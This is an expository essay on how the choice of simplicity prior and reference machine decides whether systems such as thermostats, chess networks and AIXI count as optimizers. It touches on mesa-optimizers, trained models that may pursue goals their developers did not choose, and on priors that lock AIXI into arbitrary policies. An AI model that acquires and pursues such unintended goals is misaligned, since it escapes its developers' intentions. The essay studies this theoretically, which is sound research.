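# How the choice of simplicity prior decides which systems count as optimizers

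## Optimizers, policies and description length

An optimizer is a system that selects among options by how well they serve a goal. Which systems count as optimizers matters for the safety of artificial intelligence because a system that pursues a goal will probably keep pursuing it in situations where nobody has tested it, and a training process that tends to produce such systems may give them a goal that their developers did not choose. People usually argue that a system is an optimizer by comparing descriptions rather than by direct observation. They claim either that an account of the system in terms of a goal is shorter than an account without one, or that a program that pursues a goal is shorter than other programs that do equally well in training. Length depends on the language of the description, so changing the language can change which description or program is shortest.

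### Policies and goals

A system that receives an observation and responds with an action at each time step has a *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of every possible action after every possible history of observations and actions. An observer sees only one history, but the policy also determines how likely each action would have been in all the others.

Researchers usually write a goal as a *utility function*. In the version of Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, a utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is the total it can expect to collect, with later utilities counting for less:

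V(π) = E[u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …], where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

A policy is optimal for u if, after every history, it picks an action of highest value. A goal and an environment together determine a policy, apart from ties, so the goal can be used to describe the policy. One can describe a chess player by listing its reply to each position, or by naming the goal of winning and letting a planning procedure work out the replies. In the terms of Orseau and colleagues, the list describes the player as a device, a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and the goal describes it as an agent.

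### Two meanings of "optimizer"

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. On this definition, one system can be an optimizer while another with exactly the same behaviour is not. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it runs such a search with an objective of its own.

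Other authors look only at behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If this predicts the system better than a mechanical account does, the system counts as goal-directed, whatever goes on inside it. Orseau and colleagues formalise this idea by calculating probabilities for the agent account and the mechanical, or "device", account.

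A thermostat is classified differently depending on whether optimizers are defined by their behaviour or by their internals. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau and colleagues judge the two descriptions about equally simple, which makes the thermostat a borderline case under the behavioural definition. The internal-search definition clearly excludes it because it has no set of options to search. *Selection vs Control* criticizes that definition for covering only selection processes, which can examine many candidates and keep the best, and leaving out control processes, which have to act in the world as events unfold.

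The disagreement is sharper for game-playing networks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a policy network, which proposed moves directly from the position, with a tree search that looked ahead. The network plays Go at a high level even without the search. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, as Orseau and colleagues observe, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. The network is an optimizer if judged by its behaviour, but it looks entirely reactive if judged by its internals.

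Removing the tree search around a network does not show that the network does no searching of its own. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that learned to approximate Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search. The network's "grandmaster-level" play holds only against human opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the same agent is rated 2895 against people on the website Lichess but 2299 in a tournament of engines. They also explain that it picks a move by looking up a value for the position after each legal move. Scoring a list of options in this way comes close to a search one move deep, although the literature classes the agent as "searchless" chess.

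The networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, need no such lookup and choose a move in a single pass. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that these networks have learned to look ahead to future moves internally. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the computation and found largely parallel pathways for the different candidate moves, which at least resembles a comparison of options. But in one of their positions, the network gave a queen move that checkmates at once a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. A program that tested every legal move for mate would have found the checkmate, so the network does not thoroughly search even the next move in every position.

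In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave a reason for defining optimizers by their internals, even though internals are hard to inspect. Two models can behave identically throughout training, one by searching for ways to reach an objective and the other by using a stock of heuristics, but they may behave very differently in new situations. Which one training produces depends on the *inductive bias* of the learning method, its preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, and Hubinger argues that this preference depends on the models' internals. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It plainly behaved as if it wanted to win, but Hubinger guessed that it did little internal search.

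Both meanings have problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures give odd results in some cases and can't be computed in others, and that it is hard to specify where goal-directedness begins on a mechanistic account. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

### Measuring the length of a description

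The *description length* of something is the number of bits in a description of it. A very short string is enough to show how much this depends on the language. Take 0110, and two rules that produce it:

- Mirror: start with 01 and keep appending the reversal of everything written so far.
- Flip: start with 01 and keep appending a copy of everything written so far with the 0s and 1s exchanged.

Both rules give 0110 after one step, but their results differ after that. Two toy languages each use 2 bits to encode the starting block. Language A encodes "append the reversal" in 1 bit and "append the exchanged copy" in 5 bits. Language B has the same two instructions with the code lengths swapped.

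| Rule | Next four digits | Length in A | Length in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 0110 | 3 bits | 7 bits |
| Flip | 1001 | 7 bits | 3 bits |

A *simplicity prior* gives shorter descriptions more weight, typically 2 to the power of minus the length. It favours Mirror by 16 to 1 in language A and Flip by 16 to 1 in language B. Someone who has seen only 0110 will therefore expect a different fifth digit depending on the language. Four more digits would settle the choice between the rules in both languages, because they would contradict at least one of them.

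Serious work replaces the toy languages with a universal Turing machine, called the *reference machine*, which can run any other machine's programs once it has a code for that machine. An ordinary programming language also works. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x. No algorithm can compute it for every string. Its value depends on the machine, but by the invariance theorem the values for two machines differ by at most a constant. This *compiler constant* is the number of bits needed to make one machine run the other's programs. The bound is of little use for short strings. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), for any short string and any finite continuation of it, some universal machine predicts exactly that continuation, though the choice of machine matters less as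 the string grows.

The *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who introduced it in the 1960s, does not stop at the shortest program. It adds up the weights of all programs that produce x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when its input comes from tosses of a fair coin. The word "universal" refers to the range of hypotheses, which takes in every computable one. It does not mean that there is only one such prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) stresses that different universal machines yield different priors and different predictions, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, makes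 the general point that "simplicity" is relative to a way of measuring description length just as "high probability" is relative to a probability distribution.

The universal prior takes no account of how long a program runs. A *speed prior* does. The version that Filan and colleagues propose divides each program's weight by its running time t:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Doubling the running time then lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. As a result, the strings that no program can produce within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t.

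Suppose a 20-bit program finds an answer by brute-force search in 2³⁰ steps (about a billion), and a 40-bit program reads the same answer from a prepared table in 2⁵ steps. A prior based on length alone favors the search program by a factor of 2²⁰, roughly a million. The speed prior above adds the exponent of the step count to the length, which gives 20 + 30 = 50 bits for the search program and 40 + 5 = 45 for the table program, so it favors the table program by 32 to 1. But Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior in effect counts program length twice, as Filan and colleagues show. The totals then become 70 and 85, which favors the search program again. Two priors that both penalize computing time can therefore rank the same programs differently, depending on how heavily they weight computing time relative to program length.

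The *model family*, the set of descriptions considered, is also a choice. It is easy to overlook because it is made before anything is measured. The family can contain every program of a reference machine, only short rule tables, or just four possible goals. Leaving a description out has the same effect as giving it infinite length.

### Three jobs for a simplicity prior

In the debate about optimizers a simplicity prior does three different jobs, and authors do not always say which one they have in mind.

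An observer can use a simplicity prior to choose between explanations of a system's observed behaviour, such as "it follows this table" and "it is trying to reach that place". Orseau and colleagues give each explanation a subjective probability, relative to the observer. Another observer with different background knowledge or less computing power may reasonably use a different prior.

A simplicity prior can also be used to predict which solution training will find. Many settings of a network's weights may fit the training data, and the prior then represents the inductive bias of the learning method. The argument that a bias towards short programs favours mesa-optimizers uses the prior in this way. Hubinger and colleagues also use it this way when they expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimizers. A prior used for such predictions is wrong if it misstates whether training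 tends to produce models that search, however convenient it is for the observer.

Finally, a simplicity prior can be used to choose between accounts of a network's internals once the weights are available. For example, the same layers might be described as carrying out a search or as applying a collection of rules of thumb. The better account captures more of the computation in fewer parts. Tools for inspecting networks often have this preference built in. To trace their chess network, Lin and colleagues replaced its layers with approximations in which only a limited number of features can be active at once, then pruned the resulting graph to a size that people can study.

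A simplicity prior that suits one purpose may not suit another, as AlphaGo's policy network shows. For someone predicting its play, the goal of winning is a much shorter description than the list of weights. In training, the length of that list cannot favour one solution over another, because the architecture fixes the number of weights and every setting of them takes up the same space in memory. The outcome depends instead on which functions the training process reaches easily. For someone who already has the weights and wants to know what they compute, "it wants to win" is short but unhelpful, because it fits a network that searches and a network full of heuristics equally well.

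Researchers have found that randomly chosen neural network weights tend to yield functions that are simple by the standard of a popular compression algorithm. Sterkenburg regards this as an interesting fact about the networks' inductive bias, but sees no good reason to treat it as a stand-in for "the" universal prior. A theorem about the shortest program on a universal machine therefore does not carry over to trained networks without an argument connecting the two.

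Each of the three jobs requires choosing a reference machine, a model family and a penalty for computing time, and the evidence usually leaves some freedom in those choices. Some verdicts about optimizers will be the same under every reasonable choice, while others will vary, as the fifth digit after 0110 does. The question is which verdicts depend on these choices.

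## What a change of reference machine changes

The compiler constant limits how much the length of a description can differ between two reference machines. The proof is short, and we can use it to work out when a claim such as "the goal is the shorter description" must hold on both machines.

### The invariance theorem

Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on the machine U. The string x can encode anything that people can write down, such as a record of observations, a utility function or a table of rules. Let c(U,V) be the compiler constant for running V's programs on U, that is, the length of the shortest interpreter for V that one can put in front of a program on U. The invariance theorem, in the form used by Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, states that

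K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V) for every x.

The proof starts with the shortest program that makes V print x, which has length K_V(x). U prints x when given the interpreter followed by this program, so the shortest program for x on U can be no longer than the two combined. The interpreter adds the same length for every x because it works for all of V's programs. Exchanging U and V gives a bound in the other direction, usually with a different constant. Moving from U to V therefore shortens a description by at most c(U,V) bits and lengthens it by at most c(V,U) bits.

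The invariance theorem requires a reference machine that can run any other machine's programs with a fixed number of extra bits. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, Bédard (2025) calls this property additive optimality and describes a universal machine that lacks it. That machine can imitate any other, but it accepts the other machine's program only in unary, as a row of 1s whose length encodes the program. A 20-bit program then takes more than a million digits, and a 21-bit program takes twice as many, so no fixed number of extra bits is enough.

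### When a comparison is safe

Arguments about optimizers compare two lengths, and both can change with the machine. Suppose that on U a goal-based description g is shorter than a mechanical description d. The gap is

G_U = K_U(d) − K_U(g).

In the worst case for g, the move to V shortens d by c(U,V) bits and lengthens g by c(V,U) bits. Hence

G_V ≥ G_U − [c(U,V) + c(V,U)].

The theorem guarantees the same verdict on both machines only if the gap exceeds the sum of the two compiler constants. If the gap is smaller, the verdict may still be the same, but only checking the lengths on V can settle it.

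For example, suppose U needs 300 bits to run V's programs and V needs 200 bits to run U's, for a total of 500 bits. The table compares one goal-based description with two possible mechanical descriptions.

| Description | Length on U | Length on V, in the worst case for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1,000 bits | 1,200 bits |
| Short rule table | 1,350 bits | 1,050 bits |
| Long rule table | 1,600 bits | 1,300 bits |

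The goal takes 350 fewer bits to describe than the short table on U, but could take 150 more on V. Under a simplicity prior, the odds are 2³⁵⁰ to 1 for the goal on U and could be 2¹⁵⁰ to 1 against it on V. Two observers using different machines could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each with practical certainty. Both would favor the goal over the long table, which takes 600 more bits than the goal on U and at least 100 more on V.

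How much this matters depends on the size of real compiler constants. Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ "by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) compares his estimate with later ones. Leonid Levin proposed a specific machine and thought that its constants relative to other natural choices would stay below a few hundred bits, and perhaps below several tens. John Tromp built a 425-bit universal program in combinatory logic, a very minimal programming language. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on 8-bit computers, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. With a constant of that size in each direction, a gap is safe from reversal only above 20,000 to 200,000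 bits.

The thermostat fails this test by a wide margin, since its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple. A large network may pass it. A list of a million weights at 8 bits each takes 8 million bits. If a goal and a planning procedure that give the same behaviour fit into 1 million bits, the gap is 7 million bits, and switching between ordinary programming languages will not close it. This assumes that no much shorter mechanical description gives the same behaviour, which is hard to establish because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity.

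Levin wanted constants of only tens of bits because complexity often appears in an exponent, where a small change has a large effect. Bauwens and colleagues illustrate this with a test of whether an outcome is too remarkable to be chance. The test multiplies the outcome's probability by 2 to the power of its complexity, to allow for equally simple outcomes that would have seemed just as remarkable. An outcome with complexity 100 and probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ scores 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. An outcome with complexity 1,000 and probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes it stronger evidence against chance. The scores differ by 100 bits, so two machines within Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" of each other could rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope that courts could base a standard of statistical proof on such a measure. Simplicity priors also put length in the exponent,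 so they are just as sensitive to the choice of machine.

### Fixing the machines first, or the object first

These estimates concern machines designed for general use, but the invariance theorem also covers machines designed to give a particular answer. Müller takes a string s of a million random bits and an ordinary machine, U_nice, on which s almost certainly has no short program. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0, and if its input begins with 1, it runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added to the front. Yet the probability that random input makes the machine print s is about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice and more than one half on U_bad. The theorem holds for this pair, but U_nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate U_bad, because its interpreter for U_bad has to contain s.

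Sterkenburg points out that the order of choice matters. If we fix two machines and then study an ever longer sequence, the difference between the two complexities per symbol shrinks to zero. If the constant bounding the total difference is 100,000 bits, the machines can differ by at most 0.1 bits per symbol on a sequence of a million bits, and by at most 0.0001 on a billion. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large.

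Disputes about optimizers usually start from a fixed object, such as a thermostat or a trained network. Its utility function and its rule table each have a definite size, and a critic can propose another language afterwards. Watching the system for longer produces a longer record of behaviour but does not lengthen either description. A vanishing difference per symbol would not settle the dispute either, because the odds depend on the total gap in bits, which need not shrink as the data grow.

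### Why data correct predictions but not classifications

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that evidence eventually overrides a poor choice of machine. This is true when the competing hypotheses make different predictions. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the data = 2^(K(d) − K(g)) × P(data | g) / P(data | d).

The choice of reference machine affects only the prior odds. Suppose a machine makes the true hypothesis 300 bits longer than a false one, so that the prior odds are 2³⁰⁰ to 1 against the true hypothesis. If every observation is twice as probable under the true hypothesis as under the false one, the odds are even after 300 observations. After 320, they are about a million to one in favour of the true hypothesis.

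Sterkenburg derives a more general guarantee. He measures error by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. A predictor that averages over many hypotheses, each with a prior weight, has a total loss at most −log w above that of any hypothesis with weight w. For a weight of 2 to the minus L, this limit is L bits, however long the sequence. A machine that makes the best hypothesis 300 bits longer therefore raises the limit by 300 bits in total, which matters less as predictions accumulate.

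Sterkenburg shows that every universal prior is also a weighted average over a very broad class of hypotheses, and that choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights. Good long-run prediction is guaranteed by giving every hypothesis in the class some weight, so a prior that did this without regard to simplicity would have the same guarantee. Sterkenburg finds it unclear what the preference for short programs adds. A proof that universal priors predict well is therefore no evidence that the shorter of two descriptions is the true one.

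When two descriptions make the same predictions, the data have no effect on the choice between them. The rule Mirror, which keeps appending reversals, writes 0110 over and over because 0110 reads the same backwards. So does a rule called Repeat, "write 0110 again and again". Mirror takes 3 bits in language A and 7 in language B; suppose Repeat takes 6 in A and 5 in B. Someone who uses A will favour Mirror by 8 to 1, and someone who uses B will favour Repeat by 4 to 1. Four more digits were enough to decide between Mirror and Flip, but no number of further digits will change either of these ratios.

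The same can be true of an agent description and a device description. If "it chooses whatever best serves this goal" and "it follows this table" specify the same policy, they give the same probability to every action after every history. The last factor in the formula is then always 1, so observing the system's actions never changes the prior odds, even if the observer can predict those actions perfectly. Only other evidence, such as an inspection of the internals, could change the odds, and only if the two descriptions also describe the internals.

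Hubinger's two models, one that searches and one that relies on heuristics, behave the same way throughout training, but observations from new situations could distinguish them. Until someone makes those observations, the choice between the models rests on the prior. The prior here is a forecast of what training produces, so researchers can test it by training many networks and examining which solutions come out. They can then reject a reference machine whose short programs are not the ones that training tends to find. Someone who only wants to explain the behaviour of one finished system has no comparable test.

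### Attempts to single out a natural machine

Adopting Solomonoff's stricter definition of universality does not narrow the choice of complexity functions. Kolmogorov required only that a universal machine's complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant, whereas Solomonoff required the machine to run any other machine's programs after a fixed prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every machine that meets Kolmogorov's condition, some machine that meets Solomonoff's assigns exactly the same complexity to every string.

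Specific proposals have not led to agreement either. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used Levin's machine since for any practical or theoretical purpose, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version, based on the language LISP, has found little more use. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (2024) proposes another reference machine, an interpreter for a small language called IMP2. Its complexity estimates differ from those of other models of computation, and the paper suggests that some of those models may depart from "natural" behaviour. That suggestion assumes a standard of naturalness, which is the point in dispute. Bauwens and colleagues also raise the possibility of using a large language model's probabilities in place of a universal prior, but note that people would then have to agree on a model and its training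 data.

Another approach restricts what a language may take as basic. By a familiar argument, any theory has a trivially short formulation in some language, since one can always introduce a single symbol for the whole theory. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) objects that the concepts in the trivial formulation may not be measurable. For an elementary theory with chaotic behaviour, the paper proves that the concepts that would make it trivially short cannot be measured. This restricts the choice of language for physics, but it restricts the choice less for computer programs, whose inputs and outputs are already strings that anyone can read. For instance, an observer could measure everything involved in U_bad's special treatment of s.

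Müller tried to derive the natural machines from mathematics. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, which suggests that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard for others to imitate. To make this precise, Müller defined a random walk over universal machines. After a machine reads one bit of input, its response to all further input defines a new machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, the walk picks one with equal probability; if only one does, the walk takes that one. The walk can get from U_bad to U_nice on a single 1, but getting back would take a very long run of particular bits. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, with a fixed long-run share of time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for averaging the machines' priors.

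The walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. Müller constructs an infinite series of universal machines M₁, M₂, … in which the walk passes from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of following the series forever and never coming back. It therefore does not settle down. Müller does find smaller infinite sets of machines on which a stationary distribution exists. In one of them, a certain input string resets every machine to the same universal machine, but someone has to choose that string and that machine.

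A symmetry explains why the smaller sets cannot solve the problem. We can relabel every machine's outputs with any computable one-to-one rule. If U could imitate V after a certain prefix, the relabelled U can imitate the relabelled V after the same prefix. All compiler constants within the set therefore stay the same, and so does everything that Müller's method can detect. But the relabelling can swap the string that encodes a utility function with the string that encodes a rule table, so whichever had the shorter description on an original machine has the longer one on its relabelled counterpart.

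Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. The theorems cover only one method, and the wider conclusion rests on the symmetry. The symmetry rules out any method that compares machines only by how they imitate one another. Choosing one set of machines over its relabelled counterpart requires some other reason, for instance that engineers can build those machines from few parts or that programmers find them convenient. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a most natural machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

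The same symmetry limits a more modest proposal, to admit only machines that can run each other's programs with short interpreters in both directions. A limit of 500 bits would exclude U_bad from any group that contains U_nice. But a relabelled group has the same short interpreters among its own members, so the requirement doesn't determine which group to use. Someone still has to choose a first machine. The proposal is useful once people have agreed on that machine. If they start from Python and admit every language within 10,000 bits of it in each direction, a gap of more than 20,000 bits in Python leads to the same verdict in every admitted language. The verdict is then robust relative to Python, which may be enough for people who accept Python as a starting point.

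### Replacing length by "weakness"

In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2022) proposes abandoning description length. He begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with the universal prior. Leike and Hutter had shown that claims about AIXI's performance depend on the machine it runs on. Bennett instead prefers the model that can complete the widest range of tasks, a property he calls *weakness*, because he thinks an explanation should be no more specific than necessary.

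Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, gives an exact definition of weakness. A fact is the set of world states in which it holds. A *vocabulary* is a collection of facts, and a statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. The *extension* of a statement contains every statement that includes all of its facts, and its weakness is the size of that extension. Bennett argues that if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, all behaviours are equally simple, because one can replace any statement, however long, with a single fact that holds in exactly the same states. Differences in complexity then come entirely from the vocabulary. By contrast, he proves that choosing the weakest policy consistent with the examples gives the best chance of generalising to new tasks, and he reports that in experiments this rule improved the generalisation rate by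 110 to 500 percent over choosing the simplest policy.

The result assumes that all tasks expressible in the vocabulary are equally probable, and weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose facts a and b can both hold, and the only other fact in the vocabulary, c, is compatible with a but not with b. Then a has three statements in its extension ({a}, {a, b} and {a, c}) and b has two, so a is weaker. If c were instead compatible with b but not with a, b would be weaker. Weakness therefore depends on the choice of vocabulary much as simplicity depends on the choice of machine. Bennett can answer that an organism does not choose its vocabulary, since its physical machinery fixes a finite one. That is a reasonable reply for a system that is learning, but it is less clear what an observer should do when classifying another system, because their vocabularies may differ.

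Weakness also cannot distinguish an agent description from a device description if the two are equivalent, which for Bennett means that they have the same extension. It measures what a description permits rather than how it is written, so equivalent descriptions are always equally weak.

### Relying on convergence

The remaining reply is that, although there are many machines, the choice among them stops mattering in the long run. Different universal priors almost surely come to agree as the data grow, although Sterkenburg notes that for each pair there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Sterkenburg also reports a 2023 objection by the philosopher Sven Neth that no algorithm computes a universal prior, so anyone using one must rely on a computable approximation, and the approximations don't have the same guarantee of convergence.

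The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that for any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that defeats it. At each step, one computes the probabilities that the predictor gives to 0 and 1, then writes down a digit to which it gives at most one half. This procedure is an algorithm, so the sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns to predict it. Every computable approximation to a universal prior therefore fails on some computable pattern, and two approximations may fail on different patterns and go on disagreeing. This creates Neth's dilemma, in which a defender of universal priors can answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to convergence, or the charge of uncomputability by pointing to approximations, but cannot give both answers together.

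Sterkenburg observes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior, given some universal machine and some limit on resources. Saying that a learning system approximates the universal prior is therefore uninformative unless one also names the machine. Even the exact priors would not settle which systems count as optimizers. Only their predictions converge across machines, and an agent description and a device description of the same policy make the same predictions from the start.

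## Why every policy is optimal for some goal and some prior

An agent description explains a policy by naming a goal for which the policy is optimal. Such a goal always exists, whether the system is a rock, a thermostat or a chess program, so an observer learns nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises some utility function. Researchers have shown this in three ways, by encoding the policy in the goal, in the agent's beliefs about its environment, or in the procedure that turns a goal into actions.

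### A goal that pays for the observed behaviour

For any policy π that picks one definite action after every history, we can define a utility function u_π that gives 1 at each step where the agent does what π would do and 0 at every other step. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can get. Any departure from π lowers this total. For a robot that only twitches, u_π rewards twitching, and for a rock it rewards lying still.

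The definition of u_π has to change if the agent's actions can end the run. Suppose π has the robot press its off switch at the third step and stand still at every other step. With γ = 0.9, following π earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that always stands still loses the 0.81 but keeps earning reward forever, for a total of 10 − 0.81 = 9.19, so π is not optimal for u_π. We can fix this by giving reward only as long as every action so far has matched π. Standing still at the third step then earns a total of 1.9, and π is optimal again.

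Policies that act at random are a partial exception. The value of a coin toss between two actions is the average of their values, so no utility function of this kind makes tossing the coin strictly better than taking the better action. The coin toss can be optimal only if the two actions are equally good, and then it ties with choosing either one. But if ties are allowed, the much simpler utility function that is 0 everywhere makes every policy optimal.

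The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, and used this against an argument for expecting dangerous goals in advanced AI. The argument starts from "coherence" theorems, according to which an agent should put consistent numerical values on whatever it cares about and maximise the expected sum. A highly capable system would presumably do so, and would therefore seem to pursue goals competently. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts Shah's point, using the example of a creature that just twitches around, but argues that coherence still pushes systems towards goals.

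The theorems leave open what utility can depend on. For example, a trader might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple, ending up three pennies poorer. This is irrational if only the final holdings matter, but if utility can depend on the whole history, the trader may value trading in circles.

Admitting only goals about states of the world excludes some of the goals that would make a policy optimal, but which ones it excludes depends on what counts as part of a state. Suppose a robot can either stay where it is or move on to the next of three rooms, and utility depends only on the room. Circling forever is then optimal only if the three rooms are equally good, because otherwise the robot would do better to stay in the best one. But if a counter on the wall records the robot's laps and counts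 as part of the state, the goal can be a high reading on the counter, and circling is the best way to reach it.

A better response appeals to training. Developers usually reward results, and a policy that goes round in circles gets a low score, so training may well favour systems that steer towards results. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on a claim about what training selects, and the existence of a utility function that fits the trained system gives it no further support.

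### A prior that punishes disobedience

The behaviour-matching goal is chosen to fit the policy, but fixing the goal in advance does not avoid the problem, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, whose goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI gives each computable environment ν a weight w(ν) from its universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Leike and Hutter scale this value to lie between 0 and 1.

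Their *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. The construction is slightly simpler in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016):

1. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε.
2. Give every environment a twin. The twin behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 for ever after the first departure.
3. Multiply all the old weights by ε and distribute the remaining 1 − ε among the twins. Every environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is still universal.

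Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Each environment has given the same probability to everything observed as its twin has, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. The agent now compares two options. If it continues with π, it expects the same value as under the old prior, because originals and twins treat π alike. If it departs from π, the twins pay nothing and the originals pay at most 1, so it expects at most

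ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε.

As long as the expected value of following π stays above ε, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. If that value falls below ε, the agent has little to lose by deviating from π and may do so.

With ε = 0.001 and a policy π with an expected value of 0.3, AIXI will not try any other action, even one that would bring the maximum reward for ever, because it values that action at 0.001 or less. Evidence cannot correct this mistake, because the original environments and their twins differ only in their predictions about what happens after a departure from π, and the agent never departs from it. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI still learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly. It does not learn the value of the actions it avoids.

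The resulting behaviour can be very poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right receives 1/3 on average. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will stick to that policy, although guessing at random would average 1/2. In a choice between slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine with a nonzero expected payout. The dogmatic prior has this effect only if AIXI takes later rewards into account. If AIXI considers just the next reward, it predicts sequences successfully whatever its prior.

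Leike and Hutter draw a stronger conclusion for agents with a finite lifetime, which care about nothing after some step m. Only finitely many histories are possible up to that step, and π has a positive expected value after each of them. One can therefore choose ε below the smallest of these values, so that the condition on ε always holds. For any policy, some universal prior then makes its actions the only optimal ones after every history that the policy itself can produce, and these are the only histories an observer of the system will ever see.

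A second construction, the *indifference prior*, makes all policies optimal at once, again for a finite lifetime. Suppose each step offers two actions, 0 and 1. The new reference machine reads the first m bits of a program as a list of instructions to keep or flip the agent's actions, then runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. For every program that rewards action 1 at some step, there is an equally long program that rewards action 0 instead. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

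### How far these machines are from ordinary ones

The last section discussed accepting only reference machines that can run each other's programs with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the interpreters for their two machines. The right-hand column omits a constant that depends only on the ordinary machine.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the new one | Extra bits to run the new machine on the ordinary one |
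|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(π) + K(ε) |
| Indifference | m | K(m) |

For ε = 0.001, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine needs extra bits to run the dogmatic machine's programs, most of which go to describing the policy π, which takes K(π) bits. If π is an arbitrary table of a million bits, the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits, and any sensible limit on interpreter length excludes the dogmatic machine. But if π is "always do nothing", K(π) may be a few dozen bits, and both interpreters are short. A limit of several hundred bits would then allow a machine on which doing nothing is the best way to collect reward.

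So a limit on interpreters protects against complicated dogmas but not simple ones. The dogma requires more bits when lifetimes are long, because the smallest expected value may be tiny. For example, an ε of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ adds 1,000 bits in the first column. Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural.

### Scoring policies across many environments

Perhaps a system should count as an optimizer only if it does well in many environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure of intelligence along these lines. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

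Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is the value that π achieves in ν. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter prove that little remains of this result once the two priors differ:

- For any prior used in the measure, an AIXI with some other universal prior scores as close as one likes to the minimum. One takes a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible and gives AIXI a dogmatic prior in favour of it.
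- For any fixed AIXI, some universal prior in the measure gives it a score of at most ε while another policy gets at least 1 − ε. It suffices to put weight 1 − ε on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever.
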